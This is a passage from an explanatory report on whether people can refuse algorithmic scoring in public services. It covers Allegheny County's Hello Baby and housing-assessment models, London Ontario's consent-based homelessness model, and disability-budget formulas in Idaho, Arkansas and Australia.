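| Veale | Explain on request why a family was chosen, and show parents their data | Wording in testing; online access to service records planned |
| Daro | Opt-out consent is appropriate only if the risk is minimal and written consent is impractical | Running the model "commits clients to nothing" |
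| Daro | Has an institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research, approved the opt-out? | The county has no such board |
| Daro | The explanation of the opt-out could alarm parents who distrust public agencies | Wording in testing |
| Daro | What happens if a parent with an open child welfare case opts out? | The "current thinking" is that it will not affect the case |

The second route matters most to a parent who wants to refuse. It is a fully human alternative, because she can ask for help herself or have a doctor refer her without involving a model. The county had already tried something similar when the pandemic delayed the launch. Between April and August 2020, hospitals referred 345 families directly, and Healthy Start, the local agency that serves the Priority tier, supported 239 of them.

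A mother who opts out loses the unprompted offer of help. This matters little if she knows about Hello Baby and is comfortable asking, but a mother who is isolated or depressed may never ask, and the county built the model to find parents like her.

In its answers to parents, the county promises to use the model only for voluntary services, "as described here and updated over time". This is weaker than the commitment Veale had asked for, one that outsiders could enforce and the county could not quietly change. The agreement that supplies the birth records may be a firmer limit, since Wiseman reports that the department receives them for this purpose only.

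*Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022), a post by the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), predicts how the promise will fail. A child will die, somebody will leak the father's high score, and politicians will demand that investigators see every score from then on. This is speculation by an advocacy group hostile to these models, but the county would still have the scores to hand over if politicians demanded them.

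### Does the opt-out pass the reviewer's own test?

NCCPR also argues that the design fails Daro's two conditions for an opt-out. It is right about one of them, that asking parents to opt in must be impractical. NCCPR points out that an opt-in box is no harder to provide than an opt-out box, and hospital staff, who are already supposed to tell every mother about the programme, could ask for her answer then. Daro presumed that the county chose an opt-out to maximise the number of births it could screen, which is an understandable aim but does not make asking impractical.

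The developers have another reason for not relying on parents' answers. They describe long questionnaires as invasive, and note that parents with a criminal history may hide it for fear that it will count against them. A model built on existing records spares these parents the questions but also takes away their choice about what to disclose. If the county expects some parents to withhold their history when asked, it has reason to think they would object to the county looking it up.

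It is harder to judge whether the risk is minimal. NCCPR says that running the model commits families to surrendering data that the county could later use against them. The county already held most of these records, but it had not combined them into a prediction about a newborn. A high score also prompts a home visit from a worker who must by law report suspected abuse. The county itself says that using the services "possibly" raises the chance of a report. Daro worried that workers who knew a family was high-risk would be less forgiving of minor problems, or more likely to report parents who dropped out. The county replied that it would train staff to tell poverty from maltreatment, and cited a 2017 study as evidence that any such effect is trivial.

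A mother can avoid that risk by declining the visits. The score alone poses close to minimal risk if it does stay with the analysts. The risk would be even lower if parents could have the score deleted and an enforceable rule barred investigators from accessing it.

NCCPR overstates its case in places. It says that Hello Baby forces parents to take part, although they must agree before they receive any service, and it doesn't mention that they can opt out through the website or by phone. Its comparison with California is stronger. California's Department of Social Services declared it unethical to score a whole population in this way, and said that targeting families with no child welfare history violated their privacy.

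### How many parents refuse

Neither the county nor its evaluators appear to have published the share of parents who opt out. Daro had suggested that even aggregate numbers would help show whether the parents most likely to struggle were opting out disproportionately. The county replied that its evaluation would compare people who participate with people who do not. That is a different question, because a parent can accept the score and decline the service.

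A low figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because people tend to stay with a default whether or not they like it. Some parents may never have learned that they had a choice. Lysy reports that overwhelmed hospital staff may not have given the materials to every family during the pandemic. Daro warned that parents might not remember a conversation from around the time of the birth.

Enrolment in the programme, which requires families to agree, gives a rough idea of how much the default matters. In 2023 the programme aimed to reach the fifth of families with the greatest need. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that 40% of these families, or 1,179, chose to enrol, while nearly 1,800 did not. The comparison is loose because up to three years of visits is a much bigger request than permission to run a calculation, and some families were probably never reached. More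 than 40% might well agree to an opt-in score, but it would still be likely to miss many of the parents the county most wants to find.

### What the programme has changed

The county first planned a randomised trial. The version Veale reviewed would have offered intensive help to 240 high-scoring families a year and left another 110 with only the ordinary services. He noted that similar unease about withholding help was one reason a New Zealand project involving some of the same researchers was shelved. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein had helped build a model there that used the records of a group of newborns to predict confirmed maltreatment. New Zealand never put the model into use.

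The evaluators, also from Chapin Hall, have instead followed families' records over time. A presentation from Allegheny County (2024) describes their plan to trace what happens to families after a birth, including how likely they are to have a first investigation or foster care placement. An investigation of a top-tier family does not necessarily mean that the programme failed or caused the investigation. The county had expected about 40% of such families to have an open child welfare case when the baby was born, and an investigation in the first six weeks would come before the model had run. The intensive services also covered only about a quarter of the county's population until February 2022.

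Results presented in January 2026 are encouraging. In *Hello Baby*, Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026) found fewer investigations, and fewer that confirmed maltreatment, among children born during the programme than among those born earlier. This is some evidence against the fear that home visits would bring more families under investigation. But the study compares the county only with its own past, and the programme began during a pandemic. Huhr and colleagues say the improvement would have to last to support a stronger causal claim.

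They found no effect on foster care placements, the outcome closest to what the model predicts. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2025) nevertheless lists Hello Baby first among the initiatives it credits with recently reducing placements. The county has not tested the programme with opt-in scoring, so it is unknown how much of the fall in investigations depended on scoring parents who never answered the postcard.

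## Housing for homeless people: Pittsburgh's score without an opt-out and London, Ontario's with consent

Allegheny County also uses a predictive risk model to rank homeless people for long-term housing. Most applicants have reason to want a high score because it improves their chance of getting housing, whereas a high score for a parent reported to the hotline can lead to an investigation. The county does not let anyone opt out. London, Ontario, built a model with a related purpose that covers only people who agree to it.

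### One queue for scarce housing

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) helps pay for local homelessness services. In return, it requires each area to run coordinated entry, a single system that assesses people who need housing, ranks them and refers them to programmes as places open up. In Allegheny County, people phone or visit the Allegheny Link office. Single adults can enter an emergency shelter without going through the Link, but families cannot. The ranking is used for longer-term help. Rapid rehousing helps people find a home and pay the rent, bridge housing lasts up to two years, and permanent supportive housing has no time limit and serves people with disabling conditions.

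The county has far too little of all three. It assessed more than 2,000 eligible households in 2019, but only about 800 homes became available, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). The department's *A Bumpy but Worthwhile Ride* (2021) reports that hiring more staff cut the average wait on the Link's phone line from nearly 20 minutes in 2016 to under two in 2020. The hiring did not produce more housing, and the people answering the phones, mostly with backgrounds in social work, had to learn to say no to callers.

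A person who dislikes the way the county ranks people can't simply apply to another programme in the system, because the programmes take their clients from the same list. But in a 2017 notice on coordinated entry, HUD told local systems to let people refuse assessment questions without retribution, and not to deny services to someone who refused to have their data shared, unless a federal statute required it. The first rule suits an interview but does little for a person whose records the county already holds, since the county doesn't need to ask.

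### The questionnaire people could decline to answer

From 2015 to 2020 the Link ranked people with the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), the most common housing questionnaire in the United States. A worker interviewed each person for up to 45 minutes and asked whether they had tried to harm themselves in the past year, exchanged sex for money, shared needles or lost a home because of drinking. If the person declined to answer a question, the worker recorded "Refused" and moved on.

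The New Zealand researchers who built the county's replacement tool compared people's interview answers with official records. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) reports that many people who had been in jail told the interviewer they had not. Because the score depended on the troubles people chose to reveal, a woman who left out self-harm to protect her privacy probably received a lower score.

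The questionnaire also predicted harm poorly. On the same test with pairs of people as the hotline tool, it scored only 57% to 59% for psychiatric hospital stays, jail bookings and frequent emergency room visits. It also favoured white applicants. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) found that white single adults averaged 8.4 points and Black single adults 7.5. Staff treated people with equal scores alike, but because the scores differed, 17.6% of white applicants and 14.5% of Black applicants got a place in a programme. In December 2020 the questionnaire's owners announced that they would phase it out.

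The county had good reason to replace the interview with a model built on administrative data, which was expected to make better predictions and would spare people in crisis a long list of painful questions. But the questions had also given applicants some control over what the county took into account, and they lost most of that control when the county dropped the interview.

### From county records to a score of 1 to 10

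The county introduced the Allegheny Housing Assessment in August 2020. Once a Link worker has confirmed that a caller is homeless and eligible, the software pulls her records from the county's data warehouse and calculates a score. The health records cover only care paid for by the county or by Medicaid. Less care is missing than in the hotline tool, because more than 90% of homeless people in the county's system had Medicaid or no insurance.

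The current version dates from August 2025. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), a report on its methods, describes four separate models. Each estimates the chance of one event in the next 12 months if the person stays without housing:

- at least one psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid
- four or more emergency room visits
- a booking into the county jail
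- a shelter stay or contact with a street outreach team.

County analysts started with 18,008 assessments from 2016 to 2024. They trained the models only on people who had not received housing, because housing might have prevented the events they wanted to predict. To make up for excluding people who were housed, they gave extra weight to the remaining people who most resembled those excluded. They used LASSO, the method behind the Hello Baby model, to choose predictors from 796 candidates, including 316 about mental health and addiction and 246 about criminal charges and jail. They then used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

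Each model gives the person a score from 1 to 20, which the software converts into points:

| Score on one model | Points |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5 |
| 18 or 19 | 4 |
| 15 to 17 | 3 |
| 10 to 14 | 2 |
| 5 to 9 | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 |

The points for homelessness count three times, so they make up half of the maximum:

Total = hospital + emergency room + jail + 3 × homelessness

Suppose a man scores 12 for a psychiatric hospital stay, 19 for emergency room visits, 6 for jail and 16 for homelessness. His total is 2 + 4 + 1 + (3 × 3) = 16 points out of 30. The software sorts totals into ten groups of roughly equal size, and his group determines his final score, from 1 to 10. Single people who score 10 and families who score 7 or more are the most likely to get housing.

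People with the top score are about twice as likely as the average applicant to experience each event:

| Event within 12 months | All applicants | Applicants scoring 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 12% | 29% |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 24% | 46% |
| Jail booking | 16% | 39% |
| Shelter stay or street outreach | 32% | 58% |

The tool scores between 66% and 72% on the pairs test, depending on the event. This is clearly better than the questionnaire, but its predictions about any one person are still far from certain.

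The 2025 update shows how much an applicant's chances can depend on analysts' choices. The previous version was barely better than chance (54%) at predicting further homelessness. The original developers had tried to predict homelessness and given up, partly because the people their models flagged were no more likely to die than anyone else. The county's analysts added homelessness to the outcomes the score predicts because they had evidence that housing prevents it. Men are more likely than women to use shelters, and under the new formula women's share of the single people scoring 10 fell from 30% to 23%. The county concluded that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources", but some women who would have scored 10 under the old formula may now score lower.

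Applicants also can't be sure what data the formula uses. The county's FAQ says the data include age and gender but not race. The methods report, published the same month, lists race and ethnicity among 30 demographic predictors the analysts considered, 29 of which went into the homelessness model. One of the two documents is probably wrong. Without knowing which, an applicant can hardly make an informed decision to accept the score or object to it.

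### The county's answer on opting out

In its FAQ, the county addresses whether people can opt out of having the tool determine their priority. It replies that it believes the tool assesses risk better than the old questionnaire did, and "we will use it in all situations where sufficient data are available". In practice, people cannot opt out, and the county does without the tool only when it has too little data about them.

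Accuracy is a good reason for a county to prefer one tool to another, but it does not explain why applicants should have no choice. A better reason is that they are competing for the same homes. An applicant who could choose whichever method ranked her higher would move ahead of somebody who had not thought to ask, and that person might then miss out on a home. Hello Baby does not have this problem, because parents who leave its model take nothing from other parents.

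The county points instead to human review. If a score doesn't match what a caller has said, Link staff can discuss the case with colleagues and give the person higher priority. A coordinator, not the software, makes the final decision about whom to refer, which matters for any rule about solely automated decisions. But the worker decides whether to ask for a review, and the grounds are that the score looks wrong. An applicant who thinks her score is probably accurate but doesn't want the county to search her psychiatric records has no grounds for one. Cheng and colleagues also found that strict eligibility rules leave staff little room to change someone's place on the list, and much less discretion than hotline screeners have.

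The county also shares this score more widely than a hotline score, including it in the referral to the organisation that will house the person. Clients told the county that they wanted to understand their position on the waiting list, and in January 2026 the county was still considering how to share this kind of information with them.

### The self-report version, and what "Refused" is worth

The county does have another way to score people. For applicants with thin records, Link staff use a shorter set of questions called the alternative assessment, which has 27 questions for an adult household without children. Staff must use it in any of these cases:

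- the person's county record is less than 90 days old
- she moved to the county in the last 90 days
- she has not lived there consistently
- she is fleeing domestic violence and may have been unable to use services.

Staff sometimes use it in other cases too, but they must record a reason. They most often cited gaps in the person's records or time spent living elsewhere. An applicant's objection to the use of her records was not among the main reasons.

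The county estimates that about 5% of applicants have too little data for the main score, but staff have used the alternative more often than that. In Cheng and colleagues' data on single adults, which run to March 2022, staff used it in 399 of the 2,219 assessments after the launch, or about 18%. Since staff use it this often, it could in principle also serve people who object to the main score.

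At present it would not give them what they want, because the software calculates the records-based score anyway and the county uses whichever score is higher. The person's records are therefore searched even if she answers every question. For everyone else this rule is an advantage, since a second assessment can raise their score but never lower it. Staff gave this second chance to 24.5% of white applicants and 11.8% of Black applicants, largely because the county held less data on the white applicants. Of those who took it, 30.0% of the white applicants and 15.4% of the Black applicants got a place in a programme. The groups also differed in things that affect eligibility, such as how long people had been homeless, and the numbers are small. Cheng and colleagues treat the evidence of a racial gap among these applicants as borderline. (One of them, Rhema Vaithianathan, led the development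 of the tool.)

The alternative assessment is not fully human either, because a worker asks the questions but a formula turns the answers into a score. The developers built the formula from the answers in 5,059 assessments of heads of household, made with the old questionnaire in 2016 and 2017. They converted the answers into variables that are 1 if the person gave a particular answer and 0 if not. A question that allowed "Yes", "No" and "Refused" produced two such variables, with the third answer as the baseline. The developers then used LASSO to keep the variables that helped predict hospital stays, jail bookings and emergency room visits.

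Ten of the variables that survived stand for "Refused". They cover questions about:

- ambulance trips
- contact with the police
- nights in jail
- risky behaviour
- debts
- avoiding medical help
- losing a home through drink or drugs
- mental health
- learning disability
- being locked up before the age of 18.

Each of the ten has a weight in at least one of the three models. When an applicant declines to say whether she has been in jail, the formula can adjust her score according to what happened to earlier applicants who also declined, rather than treating the question as blank.

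The developers' list does not show how large these weights are or whether they raise or lower the score. A higher score gives an applicant higher priority for housing, so a refusal might help her, but she can't know this when she decides whether to answer. The formula has probably not changed since the 2020 report, because the county's January 2026 FAQ gives the same number of weighted variables for each model. Applicants can still answer "Refused" to any question.

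The alternative has also fallen behind the main tool. It predicts the three events it was built for reasonably well (70% to 78% on the pairs test), but scores only 55% on further homelessness, which now makes up half of the main score. The questions have changed too. The one about risky behaviour used to give examples such as sharing needles, but now asks only about things "that others might consider risky". People may answer the new wording differently, but the formula is still based on answers to the old wording.

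### What shelter residents told the county

In January and February 2020, before the launch, county staff held five focus groups with 29 residents of local shelters, who were among the people the county planned to score. The county's Department of Human Services reported in its *Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020) that, overall, residents preferred the new process to the old questionnaire, which they found long and repetitive. They disliked repeatedly telling their story to strangers, and found questions about sex, hospital stays, risky behaviour and family especially upsetting. Several had seen an older person become frustrated during a phone assessment, and one of those callers hung up.

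Some people found answering questions more intrusive than having the county look up their records, which is evidence against assuming that people would rather be asked. But residents did see some fairness in the old method, because everyone had to answer the same questions.

They supported the new one, but with conditions. They worried that records would be wrong or out of date and wanted to check them. One resident, who had recently moved from another state, pointed out that the county would have few records on her. Another said that people go to hospital for different reasons, sometimes just for shelter, and that the records would not show why.

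County staff had anticipated the issue of control. Their discussion guide listed "may feel less control" as a possible drawback of the new process. They asked residents which process they preferred and how they felt about the county using information from past services, but the guide did not ask whether a person should be able to refuse. Each resident signed a consent form promising that they could leave the focus group at any time and that leaving would not affect their services, but the county made neither promise about the score.

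Clients can use the county's online portal, AccessMyInfo, to see their personal details and the services they have used, and to report mistakes. Applicants who know about the portal and can get online can therefore check at least some of the records the tool uses, but the portal doesn't show how the formula weighs them. Eticas, an outside consultancy that reviewed the tool, urged the county to explain it to clients in a friendly and accessible way. In *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed to make the information accessible and easy to understand.

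### People who stay away from services

Some people refuse much earlier, by avoiding hospitals, shelters and public agencies. A model built on administrative data can't tell this kind of refusal from a lack of need. For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who were or had been homeless, four county workers and five non-profit staff. Both the workers and the people who had experienced homelessness described this problem. The study uses a pseudonym for the tool and does not name the county, but its description matches the Allegheny Housing Assessment and draws on Allegheny County's reports.

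The researchers wanted detailed criticism from people with no technical background. They drew eight short comic strips, one for each stage in building and using the model, and left one panel blank in each. Participants first filled in the blank panel with their own ideas, then saw what the developers had done. The sessions lasted almost two hours on average.

One man described going to hospital in so much pain that he could hardly move. Staff searched him three times, apparently because his records led them to expect drugs, and he left. His decision was reasonable, but the model doesn't count any hospital visits he avoids afterwards. A county worker said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need", and that a sudden drop in hospital visits can mean that someone has moved into a tent and got sicker. A person with few records of using services can lose her place in the housing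 queue.

Other participants gave examples of people the score was likely to miss. A service provider expected a 25-year-old woman newly alone on the street to get close to the lowest score, although she might be in more danger than someone who had lived outside for years. A worker described a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses and scored 3. The worker could ask for an exception, but this took a lot of effort for one person. The other option was the alternative assessment, but the worker said staff were "really not supposed to do that". The county's public answer on opting out relies on staff to notice when a score is wrong, and this safeguard is weaker if workers feel discouraged from acting on what they notice.

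Several participants objected to the choice of harms. One service provider suspected that hospital and jail stays measured costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people. The 2025 update partly addresses this, because homelessness itself now counts for half of the score. But the county detects homelessness through shelter stays and outreach contacts, so it still misses people who avoid both.

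Consent was not one of the study's themes, and its 21 participants, recruited largely through workers and service organisations, can't represent everyone waiting for housing. None of those quoted asked for a personal opt-out. Participants wanted regular opportunities to criticise the tool and more human judgement in its use, and some wanted enough housing to make ranking unnecessary. The alternative assessment could also favour people who test well. One man who had been homeless said he got in because he was "a really good test taker".

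One woman had tried to phone the county to update her information but could not reach anyone. After learning in a session how the score worked, she decided to try again and send documents about her medical condition. A county worker said the session made her realise she could be more open with people when she gave them their scores. Even this worker, who used the tool every day, learned something new about it from two hours with comic strips, so applicants on a short phone call probably understand much less.

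### London, Ontario: asking first

London's Chronic Homelessness Artificial Intelligence model is meant to find shelter users who are heading for long-term homelessness so that staff can help them early. The city runs it only on people who have opted in, and they can withdraw at any time.

VanBerlo and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness*, trained the model on about four years of records from the city's shelter database. The model is a neural network, which passes information through layers of simple calculations whose weights it learns from past cases. It predicts whether a person will be chronically homeless in six months. In tests, it flagged 92% of the people who were chronically homeless six months later, and 65% of its flags were correct. These figures can't be compared directly with Allegheny's, because predicting long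 shelter use from earlier shelter use is a different task from predicting hospital stays or jail.

Neural networks are hard to explain, which is a problem for a system that relies on consent. The researchers added a method called LIME, which changes a person's details slightly and measures how the prediction changes, to estimate which details mattered most. A caseworker could then tell a client, for example, that the length of her recent shelter stays had raised her predicted risk. That is more than an Allegheny applicant can learn from a score between 1 and 10. But the factors that influenced the prediction may not be the reasons the person is homeless.

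The model has limits that consent can't fix. It predicts only one outcome, and its definition of chronic homelessness leaves out much of what happens to people outside the shelter system. The model may never identify someone who sleeps in a car or on friends' sofas, even if she would have consented.

London could more easily ask for consent than Allegheny County could. Its model predicts six months ahead, so if a person arrives drunk or in a psychiatric crisis, staff can wait to ask until they are able to decide. The Canadian shelter that gave up facial recognition could not wait, because a camera at the door films everyone who comes in, including people who are in no state to agree and people who have said no. London also built its model to offer extra help early rather than to rank people for a home that is available today. A person who refuses therefore loses less, but may still miss an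 offer of help that the model would have prompted.

Withdrawing consent stops new predictions about a person, but if her records were used to train the model, the developers could remove their influence only by deleting them and retraining the model.

### If a fifth of clients decline

Agencies often worry that consent will ruin their models. How much damage it does depends on who refuses. Suppose a city has 1,000 shelter clients, of whom 100 will be chronically homeless in six months, and a model as accurate as London's. If everybody agrees, the model finds 92 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 50 others. Now suppose that 200 people decline. The share of at-risk people that the model finds is then:

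Share found = share of at-risk people who agree × 0.92

If the people who decline are like everyone else, the model can still score 80 of the 100 at-risk people, and it finds about 74 of them (0.80 × 0.92 = 0.74). The city loses about a fifth of the benefit, and the remaining flags are as reliable as before.

The result is worse if the people at greatest risk are also the most distrustful, as Kuo and colleagues' interviews suggest some are. If 40 of the 100 people at risk decline, the model finds only about 55 (60 × 0.92 ≈ 55). About 57% of its flags are correct, down from 65%, because a smaller share of the people it examines are at risk. Yet a test on the people who agreed would still show it finding 92% of those at risk. The city would notice the loss only if it also tracked what happened to those who refused, and it would have to do so without using the records they had withheld.

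This calculation assumes that the model stays as good. If the developers retrain it only on people who agree, it will have fewer cases to learn from and may do worst for the kind of person who usually refuses.

For a waiting list, the agency's rule for people who decline to be scored matters more than the model's accuracy. A hypothetical example uses round numbers close to Allegheny County's in 2019, with 2,000 households and 800 homes, and assumes that 400 households decline.

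| Rule for those who decline | Homes for the 400 | Homes for the other 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Place them at the bottom of the list | 0 | 800 (50%) |
| Reserve a fifth of the homes for them | 160 (40%) | 640 (40%) |
| Assess them another way and rank everyone together | Depends on the assessment | The rest |

The first rule makes consent meaningless, because anyone who refuses gets no home. It also gives people who consent a small reason to be glad when others refuse, because their own chances of getting a home rise from 40% to 50%.

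Reserving homes keeps the two groups' average chances equal, but it can give homes to households with less need while others in the greatest need go without. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 households are in the greatest need, and 240 of them are among the 400 that decline. With 160 homes reserved for the households that decline, at least 80 of those 240 go without. The other group has 640 homes for 560 households in the greatest need, so 80 homes go to households that need them less.

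Ranking everyone together avoids this only if the two methods measure need in the same way, and in Allegheny County they do not. When the developers simulated the allocation of 415 places for single people and youths, only 176 people received a place under both the old questionnaire and the new tool. Cheng and colleagues found no correlation (−0.02) between the records-based and alternative scores of applicants who had both. That result somewhat exaggerates the problem, since staff mostly use the alternative when the records are too sparse to rely on. Still, an applicant who switched methods could end up much higher or lower on the list for reasons unrelated to her need.

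Even so, Allegheny County could let applicants who object answer the 27 questions instead, and use only that score without searching their records. They would have to give up the right to the higher of two scores, because otherwise everyone would have a reason to object. The county would also need to rebuild the alternative score so that it predicts homelessness, and tell applicants how it treats questions they refuse to answer. Some would answer strategically, as some did before 2020. The interviews would take staff time, but the Link already conducts them with many of its single applicants.

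## Disability support: care budgets set by formula in Idaho, Arkansas and Australia

Many disabled people rely on public money for help with getting out of bed, washing, eating and leaving the house. Idaho and Arkansas have used formulas to decide how much help each person gets, and Australia plans to start in 2027. Most people assessed for disability support already have help and can lose some of it when the formula changes, whereas Allegheny County's housing applicants hope to gain a place.

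### From an assessment to hours of care

An assessor asks what the person can do alone and records each answer as a number. Software then converts the numbers into money or hours. One way is a weighted sum, as in this invented formula for a yearly budget:

Budget = $14,000 + $6,000 × (self-care score, from 0 to 4) + $9,000 × (1 if the person needs supervision at night)

A man who scores 3 for self-care and needs supervision at night gets $14,000 + $18,000 + $9,000 = $41,000. If another assessor had given him a 2 for self-care, he would get $35,000. At $20 an hour, that is 300 fewer hours of care a year, or almost six hours a week.

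Idaho used a formula to set care budgets. Arkansas sorted people into groups and gave each group a set amount of care, so a changed answer on the assessment could make no difference or move someone into a group with far fewer hours. Australia plans to estimate the hours of help a person needs and multiply them by a price, with other methods for things like wheelchairs.

A formula can set care budgets without machine learning. Idaho's analysts fitted their weights to past records with ordinary regression and ran the result in a spreadsheet, while Arkansas used fixed sorting rules. This simplicity makes little difference to someone who wants to refuse, because a calculation she didn't choose still sets her care, and she may not find anyone with the power to override it. But a simple formula is easier to explain than a neural network, so an agency has less excuse for keeping it secret.

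Refusing the assessment usually means refusing the support, because an agency can't decide what to fund until it knows what a person needs. Where the agency repeats the assessment every year, someone can lose her care by declining once, even after a decade of cooperating. But a person can accept the assessment and still object to the formula. She might answer all of a nurse's questions and want the nurse to decide her hours of care, as nurses in Arkansas did until 2016. An agency that won't offer the assessment without the formula treats that objection as a refusal of care.

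### Idaho: a budget formula kept as a trade secret

In 2011 Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare changed the tool that set yearly Medicaid support budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets fell, some by 20% or 30%. The state sent letters that gave the new amounts but did not explain the cuts. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the tool worked, officials called it a trade secret. The organisation's lawyers sued in 2012, in K.W. v. Armstrong, and obtained the formula through the lawsuit.

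The state built the formula on poor data. It threw out about two-thirds of its past records because they contained errors or made no sense, then fitted the weights to the rest. No recipient could have known this when an assessor visited, so even those who cooperated willingly had not given informed consent to having the formula set their budgets.

In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction protecting recipients' budgets, because Idaho's notices had not explained why the amounts fell. In 2016 the trial court held that the tool was so unreliable that it set budgets arbitrarily. This violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes a benefit away. The court ordered Idaho to fix the tool, test it regularly, and make sure that each recipient had a suitable representative to help challenge a budget.

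Under a settlement approved in 2017, the state agreed to design a new method with advice from disabled people and to protect existing budgets in the meantime. It chose the Supports Intensity Scale, a different assessment that measures how much help a person needs with each activity. The recipients won a better formula and a fairer way to challenge it, but not the right to have a person set their budget instead.

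### Arkansas: from 56 hours to 32

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, needed help to get out of bed and use the toilet. The Verge reported in 2018 that she had been receiving 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 a nurse reassessed her, entered her answers into a computer and told her she would get 32, although her condition had not improved.

Until then, Arkansas nurses had used their own judgement to set each person's hours of care. Under the new system, nurses asked a long list of questions, and a formula used about 60 of the answers to put each person into one of 23 groups. Nurses could not explain the results, and some told clients that the computer had decided. Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas had to go to court to learn how the groups worked.

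They found mistakes that neither a nurse nor a client could have seen. Van Toorn's *United against algorithms* (2024), an overview of disability campaigns against such systems, reports that coding errors left diabetes and cerebral palsy out of the calculation and reduced care for hundreds of people. The questions could also make people look healthier than they were. An assessor might record that a person whose foot had been amputated had no foot problems, which was literally true.

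In Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the formula on the people who had sued. In May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, struck down the rule that had introduced the formula, because the department had not properly told the public that the formula was replacing nurses' judgement. He did not decide whether the formula was accurate, and the department could introduce another one if it followed the correct procedure.

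In January 2019, Arkansas introduced a new assessment and standard times for tasks such as bathing and dressing. A client can argue about a standard time because she knows how long it takes her to get dressed, but she still can't choose to have a nurse set her hours without using the standard times.

Arkansas also made a second system a condition of care. *The Automated Welfare State* describes an app the state adopted to meet a federal requirement to verify that carers were working. The app could register a breach if a carer left the property to run an errand or go out with the disabled person. Federal rules made location tracking optional, and Virginia used the available exemptions, so Arkansas could have offered its clients more choice than it did.

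### Australia abandons its first plan

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for about 750,000 people, whom it calls participants. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) runs the scheme. In 2020 the government proposed independent assessments, in which a health professional under contract to the government would meet each person once and score their abilities. The scores would help decide who could join the scheme and which of 400 template budgets they would start from.

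The government argued for a standard assessment on grounds of fairness as well as cost. The existing method favoured people who could pay for a thick file of recent medical reports or who had a helpful doctor. A standard assessment would have reduced that advantage, along with staffing costs and processing time.

Disability groups in Australia argued against the planned assessments, saying that a stranger could not understand a complicated life in one meeting and that people should be able to submit reports from professionals who knew them. The government dropped the plan on 9 July 2021. Individuals had no right to refuse the assessment, so campaigners had to stop it for everyone.

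Software continued to influence budgets afterwards. The agency's tools produce a typical support package from facts such as diagnosis and age, and staff can change it. Van Toorn reports signs that staff often left the package unchanged because they lacked training and time. In 2023 disabled activists began a campaign against what they called "RoboNDIS", the use of algorithms to generate support plans, and demanded a public inquiry. The government denied that any "massive algorithm program" was behind the scheme.

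### The new budgets due in April 2027

Parliament changed the law in 2024 to allow a different method, and in September 2025 the government chose to base it on the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN). This assessment comes from the University of Melbourne and the Centre for Disability Studies, and Australian disability services have used versions of it for 20 years. The government first planned to start in mid-2026. After a consultation that drew 1,518 responses, it postponed the start to 1 April 2027, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026).

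Participants aged 18 and over will move first, and the government expects everyone to have moved by December 2030. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, sets out the steps:

1. An NDIA assessor talks with the participant about 12 areas of life, such as mobility, self-care and communication, and records how often she needs support and how much.
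2. A questionnaire covers her circumstances, including where she lives and what help she gets from family and friends.
3. If she needs something more specialised, such as a home modification or support with epilepsy, the assessor completes one or more of 23 further assessments.
4. Rules convert the results into funding under 18 categories. She can spend the money in eight of them flexibly, while the rest is tied to a stated purpose.

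For help at home, the calculation in simplified form is:

Funding = (assessed hours − hours allowed for unpaid help) × hourly price × adjustment for remoteness

In an invented case, a woman needs 30 hours of support a week, the agency subtracts eight for her mother's help, an hour of support costs $70 and there is no adjustment for remoteness. She gets 22 × $70 × 52 = $80,080 a year. Without her mother's help she would get $109,200. The help therefore saves the scheme $29,120 a year, although nobody may have asked the mother whether she wants to go on helping. People who responded to the first consultation wanted the government to treat such help as voluntary and finite, and not to let it determine funding.

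The government has not yet published the real weights. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS rules public consultation new framework planning how feedback was actioned* (2026) promises more detail later in 2026, after further testing. The second consultation closed on 14 October, and the department's *New Framework Planning and NDIS Supports Consultation* (2026) promises full drafts of all eight sets of rules by the end of the year. Until the details are published, participants can comment on the assessment but can't work out how it would affect their budgets.

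### Who can change the result

*NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025), published by Guardian Australia, reported a November 2025 briefing in which an NDIA director told staff that the calculated budget was "not a recommendation". The delegate, the official who signs off the plan, can accept the assessment behind the budget or ask for another, but can't change the amount. An agency spokesperson replied that "it is not an automated system", because trained people would carry out the assessments.

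Both statements can be true, because a person gathers the information but nobody at the agency can look at a plainly inadequate budget and simply raise it. The August paper confirms the direction of the change by proposing a default amount for community participation support, in place of one that depends on a delegate's discretion.

The change also limits appeals to the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body that reconsiders government decisions.

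| | Current plans | New plans |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Drafts a typical package | Calculates the budget |
| Delegate | Can change the amounts | Can accept the assessment or order another |
| Tribunal | Can change the plan | Can check the assessment and calculation, and order another assessment |

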